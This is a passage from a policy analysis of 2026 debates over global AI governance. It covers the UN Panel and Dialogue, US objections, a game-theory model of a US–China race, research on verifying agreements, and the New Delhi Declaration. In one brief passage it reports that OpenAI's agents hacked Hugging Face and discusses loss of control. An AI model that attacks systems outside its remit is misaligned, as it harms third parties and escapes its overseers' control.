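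At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in the Brookings forum understood the resolution to guarantee only one more meeting.

### What became of the Global Fund

The Fund has moved slowly. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. He replied in July 2025 with voluntary options that would help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The UN hoped that much of the money would come from companies and philanthropists, according to its progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*. Guterres gave the $3 billion figure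 in New Delhi. Five months later, in Geneva, he said he would "shortly submit" his recommendations to the General Assembly.

As of November 2026, the Fund still seems to be only a proposal. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will have to build on after Guterres's term ends on 31 December. A related, cheaper scheme has advanced further. By July, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network that shares knowledge and training on AI.

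The Fund would have no regulatory role. Its purpose overlaps with a concern Kratsios raised himself, that many countries were short of the money and technical skill to adopt AI. The disagreement here is mostly about who should supply the help and on what terms.

### The call for a risk management framework

Guterres asked for more at a press conference on 16 September. He said that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that it was developing faster than anyone could understand the risks. Some of them wanted a pause. He thought that pauses by individual companies would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If AI development ought to slow when the risks become too great, he said, "we need more than good intentions".

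Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, Guterres called on leaders to "work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework". Slodkowski reported for Reuters in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) that he wanted the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. Independent oversight would back the framework, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

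At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres added a deadline to his proposal. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged member states to develop the framework within a year and asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The one-year deadline falls long after he leaves office.

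It is hard to say how strong a framework Guterres had in mind. It could be voluntary, like the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published for organisations in 2023. But independent oversight suggests something firmer, since somebody would need access to companies' systems, and companies would need a reason to grant it. In his public calls, Guterres has not said whether that access would be compulsory, which is the main question for the United States.

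### "Bureaucracies and centralized control"

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can license, inspect, fine or forbid anything. Kratsios had warned in New Delhi against making AI "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", but "centralized control" is the wrong description of these two bodies. One speaker at the Brookings forum thought the UN's most plausible role was as an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions. The Dialogue's mandate provides for less than that.

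The word "bureaucracies" is a fairer description. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, coordinate the Dialogue's secretariat with a UN office for digital technology. Guterres has added a pledge, a network and a disclosure initiative, and has proposed a fund. But the bureaucracy is small, because the Assembly told him to support the Panel and the Dialogue with existing resources and voluntary contributions. More importantly, AI companies are not legally "subject to" it.

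A better argument for the American position is that voluntary bodies can lead to binding rules, by first establishing an agreed account of the problem and then a list of actions that governments agree on. Climate policy developed roughly this way. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. They adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for richer countries, in 1997. The UN's experts had at least the scientific part of this model in mind when they proposed the Panel.

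Some supporters of the Dialogue describe it in similar terms. According to the Global Network Initiative, a moderator at a side event in Geneva said that norms, standards and meetings like the Dialogue could give direction "while regulation follows". *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, published by NYU's Center on International Cooperation in January 2026, proposed using the Dialogue to produce a global roadmap for AI governance, anchored in the UN. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that he wanted global regulatory frameworks, so Washington could reasonably suspect that he saw the Panel and the Dialogue as a first step toward them.

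Kratsios made this argument more precisely in September 2026, when he told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". "Drift" describes the risk much better than "control". By using the word, he also conceded that dialogue is not yet the kind of global governance he objects to.

The climate precedent is less alarming for Washington than it first looks, though. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, so the targets never bound it. An AI treaty would likewise bind the United States only if it ratified it. American companies might still have to follow the treaty's rules in countries that joined, but they already face foreign rules made outside the UN, such as the EU's. The possibility of drift is a good reason for the United States to be careful about the "common understandings" that governments are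 supposed to agree on in 2027. It is a weaker reason to stay out of the negotiations, where the United States could object to the wording.

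## Why does the administration oppose global governance, and how do its critics answer?

Kratsios gave four reasons in New Delhi for opposing global governance of AI. He argued that central control would slow adoption, that different peoples need different rules, that safety policy favours big companies and shuts out poor countries, and that powers created for safety can be used for tyranny. A fifth reason, that the United States would lose its lead over China if it held back, comes mainly from President Trump's orders and speeches. Most of these reasons are much stronger against a world regulator than against a voluntary forum, and the administration rarely specifies which it means.

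### Slower adoption, and the nuclear comparison

The administration's first argument is that AI will bring enormous gains if people use it widely, but bureaucracies hold back the use of technologies they control, so putting AI under central control would forfeit much of the gain. Kratsios supported the claim about bureaucracies with one historical example, nuclear power.

He had a point about the lost benefits, since reactors make electricity with very little air pollution or carbon dioxide. Fear also caused some of that loss. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy then closed its reactors. Germany shut its last three in 2023.

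In the United States, though, money mattered at least as much as fear. Utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Construction costs also kept rising. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, contributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

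So regulation was one of several causes, and it was national. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that governments founded in 1957, doesn't license reactors and cannot close them. Its statutory aim is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It trains engineers, advises on safety and inspects civilian nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Those inspections probably helped the technology spread by making supplier countries more willing to sell it. France belonged to the IAEA, as Italy and Germany did, and built one of the world's largest reactor fleets.

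India, the summit's host, would have been a better example for Kratsios. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to control nuclear exports, and India remained largely shut out of the trade until the group made an exception for it in 2008. In that case, an international arrangement did slow nuclear power in a poor country. But the group consisted of exporters, with the United States in a leading role, and was more like American chip controls than like the UN's Global Dialogue.

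The history of nuclear power therefore supports Kratsios's worry about fear and costly rules. It gives little support to his conclusion about global governance, because the countries that gave up nuclear power did so through their own voters and governments, the local control he recommends.

Critics can also cite Kratsios's own view that the public will not trust AI without policy frameworks. If he is right, some rules speed up adoption. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise warned in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. The administration could reply that, under light regulation, people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by late 2025. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks adoption has to wait for strict rules, but it doesn't show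 how people would react to a serious accident.

### Local needs and harms that cross borders

Kratsios's second argument is that AI rules should be local because needs differ. It depends on the unstated premise that one country's decisions about AI mostly affect its own people.

Many uses of AI, such as marking school essays or helping a court with sentencing, are mainly a matter for the people who live where it is used. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that risks may appear differently in different countries because adoption, infrastructure and institutions vary.

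The same report, written by independent experts with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, also covers dangers for which the premise fails. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and they can attack victims in other countries. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The experts found it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits novices, but an epidemic would spread beyond the country with lax rules.

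Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the problem harder. Their developers cannot recall them after release, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. If one government allowed the release of a dangerous model, people everywhere could get it, including in countries that had banned it.

The evidence is weaker for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Their evidence ends in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. That incident fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss as speculation.

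Defenders of the American position can accept all this and still oppose global governance. Countries already deal with cross-border crime through their own laws and agreements with one or two partners, and the United States has tried something similar with AI. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a channel for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune). Such two-country agreements could cover a lot while only a few countries can build the most capable models. They would cover less as more countries catch up, because a single country outside the agreements could release an open-weight model to everyone.

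Guterres's warning about fragmentation is a second objection to purely local rules. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how large the costs would be. But the Trump administration believes that fragmentation within the United States has large costs.

### The attempt to override American state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order against state AI laws. He complained that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" made compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states' laws reached beyond their borders. He wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard.

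The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also called for a legislative proposal to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions including child safety and states' own purchases of AI.

Almost a year later, the override is still mostly a goal. The White House sent Congress a framework for legislation in March 2026. In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general, called such laws illegal because they made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with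 a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. In a separate suit over a California law on training data, a district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction and the company appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Other states kept pursuing AI legislation. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors.

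In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But in November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. As of 29 November, Congress had passed nothing, the Federal Trade Commission had not finalized a proposed statement claiming that federal law displaced some state rules, and Democrats were about to take over the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

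This campaign is hard to reconcile with the claim that governance must be local. Coloradans and Texans have different needs too, and Trump's complaint about 50 sets of rules is the same as Guterres's complaint about fragmentation. A company that sells in 100 countries would face more sets of rules than one that sells in 50 states.

The administration can reasonably answer that the American states form one market under one constitution, with an elected Congress that can make law for all of them, while the world has no such legislature. This is a good reason to treat the nation differently from the UN. However, the argument is about which bodies have the authority to make rules, and it would hold even if everyone on earth had identical needs.

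The administration is seeking stronger central control at home than anything Guterres has proposed for the world, because a federal override would bind even states that had voted against it, while a treaty binds only the countries that join.

### Big companies and poor countries

Kratsios also said that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". The reasoning is mostly about fixed costs. If a rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 million loses a fifth of it, while one with revenue of $100 billion loses 0.002%. Developers in poor countries tend to be small, so strict rules would drive out small and foreign competitors and leave the market to a few large American and Chinese companies.

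The administration has supplied little evidence for this claim. Justice Department lawyers wrote in the Colorado case that the state's requirements would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups", Prentzel (2026) reported. Trump's order contains the same assertion, but neither gives a figure for the burden.

Research on the EU's data protection law, which Vance had attacked in Paris for its costs to small firms, gives the argument more support. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, by more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly to the benefit of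 Google and Facebook. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law caused about a third to disappear and halved the number of new apps.

These large effects came from rules that governments had designed to protect people, not to help Google. But the law covered firms of nearly every size, whereas most proposals on frontier AI don't. California and New York, for instance, passed laws on catastrophic risk that apply only to developers of large advanced models. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model would have little or nothing to do under such a law.

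The cost of development is also a much larger barrier to small companies than regulation. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10 per cent of people used AI at the end of 2025, which Kratsios himself attributed partly to a lack of money and skill.

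The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because outsiders rely on them and safety rules could restrict them. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that when his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open model from China instead. Roytburg pointed out that the testing and verification OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing would be easiest for a few well-funded companies. At the same Council meeting, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

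Pakistan's warning also applies to the United States, whose export controls on advanced chips deny technology to other countries in the name of security. If keeping poor countries out is a reason to reject global safety rules, it is also a reason to doubt some national ones. Rule-writers could probably address Kratsios's objection by exempting small developers and treating open models carefully, but that would not satisfy someone who expects the exemptions to shrink over time.

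### Safety powers and tyranny

Kratsios's warning about "tyrannical control" seems to reflect a concern that the powers needed to enforce limits on AI could be abused. An enforcer must know who is training which models and be able to stop them. It could also use those powers to spy on rivals, suppress unwelcome ideas or keep the best AI for itself. On this reasoning, creating such powers to prevent an accident that may never happen means accepting a different serious danger.

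People who want verified agreements take this seriously. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They proposed monitoring only very large computing facilities, using methods that keep the contents of models secret, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Smaller users would be outside the system.

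Critics of the administration also doubt that rejecting international control would leave power widely spread. They argue that it would leave AI in the hands of the governments and companies with the most computing power. Delangue told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

Trump's own statements give the critics an example of how much control a government can acquire over AI without the UN. In September 2026 he wrote that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

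Kratsios could answer that national power has limits that world power would lack. American courts can overrule a president, voters can remove one, and a company or a scientist can move abroad, whereas nobody could move away from a world regulator. This is a strong argument against a single global authority with enforcement powers.

This argument is much weaker against an agreement that countries can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving countries a plausible way out, because governments may change their minds about the risks of AI faster than they do in other fields, and a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. The drawback is that nobody can count on the agreement lasting if it is easy to leave. The argument is weaker still against the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, which cannot enforce anything.

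### The race with China

Trump wrote in his December 2025 order that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argued that a one-sided halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument is that the leader in AI will gain great economic and military power, and that China would not slow down if the United States did, so American restraint would only change which country leads.

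Most critics accept this as an objection to restraint by one country alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, partly supports the objection. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its early progress from copying the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy and would need 12 months to catch up. The leader could therefore pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests, but it would eventually lose the lead. Gan also found that some domestic safety rules lower the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger for the world if the rival keeps racing.

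An agreement in which both countries hold back is a different matter. A small game shows why they might fail to reach one, and when they would not want one at all. Suppose that the United States and China each choose to race or to hold back, and that the following numbers measure how good the result is for a country:

- If both hold back, each gets 50.
- If both race and avoid a disaster, each gets 60, because the benefits of AI arrive sooner.
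- If only one races and there is no disaster, the racer gets 90 and the other gets 10.
- If there is a disaster, both get 0. The chance of one is the same whether one country races or both do.

The table gives the average result for one country under three beliefs about how likely racing is to end in disaster. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the two countries do | 5% danger | 30% danger | 50% danger |
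|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 57 | 42 | 30 |
| This country races alone | 85.5 | 63 | 45 |
| This country holds back alone | 9.5 | 7 | 5 |

With a danger of 30 per cent, the two countries face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if they held back (50 each) than if they raced (42 each), but each has a reason to race whatever the other does. By racing, the United States gets 63 instead of 50 if China holds back, and 42 instead of 7 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 42.

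If the danger is only 5 per cent, there is no dilemma. Both countries prefer a race (57) to mutual restraint (50), so an agreement would achieve nothing. With these payoffs, mutual restraint becomes better for both once the danger exceeds about 17 per cent, the point at which 60 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 50. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a longer game with different numbers, in which two safe players earn 59 each and two unsafe ones earn 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The threshold in that game is about 13 per cent.

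At 50 per cent, if China holds back, the United States now does better by also holding back (50) than by racing alone (45). Each country would still race if it expected the other to, because 30 is better than 5. The two countries therefore mainly need to trust each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind, in which it makes sense for a country to hold back as long as its rival does too.

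Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result with a more detailed model. They set the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15 per cent and varied how bad the catastrophe would be. When governments think it bad enough compared with the prize for winning, both prefer to pause. They are most tempted to race when the two countries are nearly level. In another possible outcome, more uncomfortable for Washington, the leader pauses out of caution and the country behind races to overtake it.

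Other assumptions can rule out an agreement from the start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each state cares about its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and in its model every state cuts safety to the minimum. But the model leaves the danger of disaster out of the states' calculations, so the result describes governments that ignore it. A government that expected to share in the disaster would calculate differently.

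### What verification would change

In the earlier case with a danger of 30 per cent, suppose both countries agree to hold back and hire inspectors. A country that cheats unnoticed gets 63. If the inspectors catch it early, its rival starts racing too and it gets only 42. Keeping the agreement gives each country 50, which is better than cheating if the chance of detection is above 62 per cent. Inspections must also reduce each country's payoff by less than 8, the difference between 50 and 42, or both would rather race.

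The timing of detection matters as much as its likelihood. If the inspectors catch the cheat only after it has gained a lead that makes its result worth 49, the chance of detection has to be above 93 per cent to deter cheating. If that result is worth more than 50, even certain detection would not deter it.

Gan writes that agreements "have a clock" because countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a country that breaks out later can advance faster and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the time to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and both countries have reason to keep the agreement for only about the first 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and a fixed rate of growth in computing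 power, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact number of months.

### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

Researchers have proposed many ways to do so, and most focus on the large data centres that the most capable models need. Baker and colleagues described six. Inspectors could use security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like electricity use. They could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Each method would give separate evidence, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them.

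The verification methods that depend on people are closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that whistleblowers and interviews have been used in other fields and need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which is a weakness in a country that punishes leaks harshly.

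The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade them until engineers made substantial progress. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise concedes that today's AI chips probably could not withstand a determined government.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a coded fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Inspectors can later ask the owner to show that its declared work matches the fingerprint, so they need not read all the data as it passes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research itself, including ways to find secret projects. These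 checks would matter if researchers learned to get the same capabilities from far fewer chips, because counting chips would then reveal less.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that outsiders can detect a data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The evidence comes from one analysis and doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found or how well a government could hide one. The paper also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical ones do.

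Sceptics have a deeper objection about verification. Inspectors under nuclear treaties could measure physical things, and under one US–Soviet treaty they told missile types apart by the neutrons the missiles gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because no measurement reliably shows that a system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for a rule that models must be safe, but less serious for a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size, since inspectors could measure chips, buildings and electricity.

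Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's model omits this risk, which may be the biggest drawback for the United States because it has the most valuable AI secrets to lose.

On present evidence, two governments could probably use intelligence and insiders to check compliance with a limit on very large training projects moderately well. They could probably do it better after several years of work on the hardware. They could not yet confidently check what every model does or find every small secret project. The administration would be justified in refusing a strict treaty that it had to rely on today, but that is no reason to refuse research on verification, which could show whether a better treaty is possible.

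### The beliefs that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement over China depends on how dangerous racing is. Roytburg reported that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" in September 2026. For someone who believes that, the first column of the table applies, and an agreement has only drawbacks. Guterres and Bengio think the danger is high enough to justify shared limits. The two sides can reach opposite conclusions even if both are rational and care about human welfare.

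They may also differ on three other questions of fact. The first is whether China would keep an agreement, and whether others would discover a violation in time. The second is how much the winner of the race would gain, because a country loses little by holding back if being second is nearly as good as being first. The third is how likely voluntary bodies such as the Global Dialogue are to gradually move towards binding rules.

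Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements. Tests of verification methods would help show whether cheating can be detected, and records of AI accidents would help show how dangerous AI is. But governments have to choose before they have that evidence, so the UN Panel's "evidence dilemma" applies here too. Bengio and colleagues warned that acting too early could entrench measures that don't work.

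## What did the summit's declaration say, and why did the United States sign it?

The final text of the New Delhi Declaration has fewer than a thousand words, excluding the list of signatories (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It has a preamble, then a short passage on each of the summit's seven themes, which the hosts called chakras, or pillars. Most of the passages state a general aim and then mention a related voluntary initiative.

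| Pillar | General aim | Initiative | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Make AI resources cheaper and easier to get | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Spread useful applications, including open-source ones | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "take note" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Build trust in AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools | "recognize" |
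| Science | Give researchers more access to AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Help people get knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging good practice | "take note" |
| Human Capital | Teach AI skills and retrain workers | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note" |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Make AI use less energy | Guiding principles; an infrastructure playbook | "recognize"; "take note" |

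The declaration's verbs commit the signatories to very little. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" implies neither approval nor disapproval. The New Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but its negotiators would have known the convention. "Recognize" is slightly more favorable, since recognizing something means accepting that it exists or matters, but it obliges nobody to join or pay for it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, at least once under every pillar, and "non-binding" appears three times.

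The declaration comes closest to a promise in its preamble, where the signatories say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". In the last paragraph, they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It is hard to think of a government action that would clearly violate either statement.

Governments could also sign the declaration without joining the initiatives, which had far fewer supporters. As of February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank. They included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but not the United States. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some initiatives because they duplicated the UN's work, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's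 Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an advisory firm's account. The United States was unlikely to share that objection.

### The passage on security

The three-sentence passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" is the part of the declaration closest to AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley Park summit.

In the first sentence, the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They want AI to be trustworthy so that people will use it and gain from it, which is much the same reason Kratsios had given in his speech for policy frameworks. The Bletchley signatories, by contrast, had started from the possibility of catastrophic harm.

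In the second sentence, the signatories first note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It is unclear whether "security" here means protecting AI models from thieves and hackers or protecting people from somebody who uses a model to build a weapon. The signatories then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. Any government can call its own policy "appropriate". The EU can apply the word to the AI Act, a binding law with large fines, and the United States can apply it to having no such law.

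The third sentence is about the Trusted AI Commons, which CPPR describes as a planned open collection of benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. A government such as Tanzania's could use a shared benchmark to check whether an AI system it wanted to buy treated people fairly. This could help the many countries that lack the expertise to design such tests. But no government or company has to use the tools or act on the results.

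### What is missing

The declaration sets no limits on what anyone may build. It does not require anyone to test models or report accidents, and it includes no way to check whether governments follow it. The words "risk", "harm", "regulation" and "human rights" do not appear. The word "governance" is also absent, which helps explain how the United States could sign just after rejecting global AI governance.

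The New Delhi declaration also contains no references to AI safety, compared with 15 in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text and six in the Paris one, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

The declaration does not mention the UN Panel or the Global Dialogue, although Guterres promoted both at the summit. The only possible allusion is a phrase about working "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", which could refer to many initiatives.

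Some news reports made the declaration sound more substantial than it is. An AFP dispatch, published by Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), described the declaration's "cautious tone" on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of these risks. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions. Those words are not in the text either, though other summit documents and many of the speeches covered such subjects.

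### The draft of 10 February

The declaration's wording was settled well before the summit. On 10 February, officials in Brussels sent the EU's member states a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It matches the final text apart from small corrections. For example, the hosts corrected "to fostering" to "to foster" and filled in a blank list of countries.

So nobody softened the text in response to Kratsios's speech, which came ten days later. India presumably sent the same draft to Washington. If it did, Kratsios or his staff could have known what the declaration said when he told the summit that the United States rejected global governance.

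The EU's copy is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. The names of the summit's working groups, and one group's proposal, suggest that wording about safety and inclusion was replaced. The "Safe and Trusted AI" group corresponds to a pillar called "Secure and Trusted AI", and the group that Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists as "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" corresponds to one called "Access for Social Empowerment". The "Safe and Trusted AI" group had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the Trusted AI Commons.

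DGA Group wrote that some provisions appeared to have been softened "under external pressure", and noted that inclusivity had been a central theme of Modi's speech. It did not name the source of the pressure. The United States is an obvious candidate, since it had reportedly questioned the words "sustainable and inclusive AI" in Paris and had removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

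But Britain had renamed its institute first, calling it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so using "secure" instead of "safe" fits British policy at least as well. India may also have needed little persuading. Singh and colleagues write that it did not push for the word "safety" in the declaration and had already shifted its attention from the risks of frontier AI to practical uses. Without the earlier drafts or an account from a negotiator, nobody outside the talks can tell which country asked for which change.

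### The release and the number of signatories

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That evening Vaishnaw, the technology minister, told reporters it would come a day later because he wanted more signatures. The declaration already had more than 70, compared with about 60 in Paris. He said it was natural for a summit of this size to "set a number so that the record is always here", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

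Vaishnaw also said that "all the major countries have already signed", but he named none and told the journalists not to speculate about anyone they thought was missing. If he was counting the United States, it had signed by the evening of Kratsios's speech, and the public only found out on Saturday. He may have been exaggerating, but his remark is a reason to doubt that Washington changed its mind overnight.

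Few people outside the negotiations knew what the text said at that point. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), a press release from that Friday, quoted one line about sharing the benefits of AI with humanity. AFP reported in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* that the text was still unpublished on Saturday afternoon. The declaration was published that evening, with the United States and China among the signatories.

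Published counts of the signatories differ, mostly because countries kept joining. Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, a total of 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. One more country must therefore have joined after 24 February, but the list has no dates to identify it. Accounts that give 92 countries plus the two organisations count the organisations twice.

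The list includes both Iran and Israel, and both Russia and Ukraine. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that this breadth was "by design", because the declaration consists of commons, playbooks and guiding principles that create no hard expectations. Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa are not on the list. CPPR does count Nigeria among the countries that endorsed the Trusted AI Commons, so Nigeria did roughly the reverse of the United States.

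### How the text differs from the Paris statement

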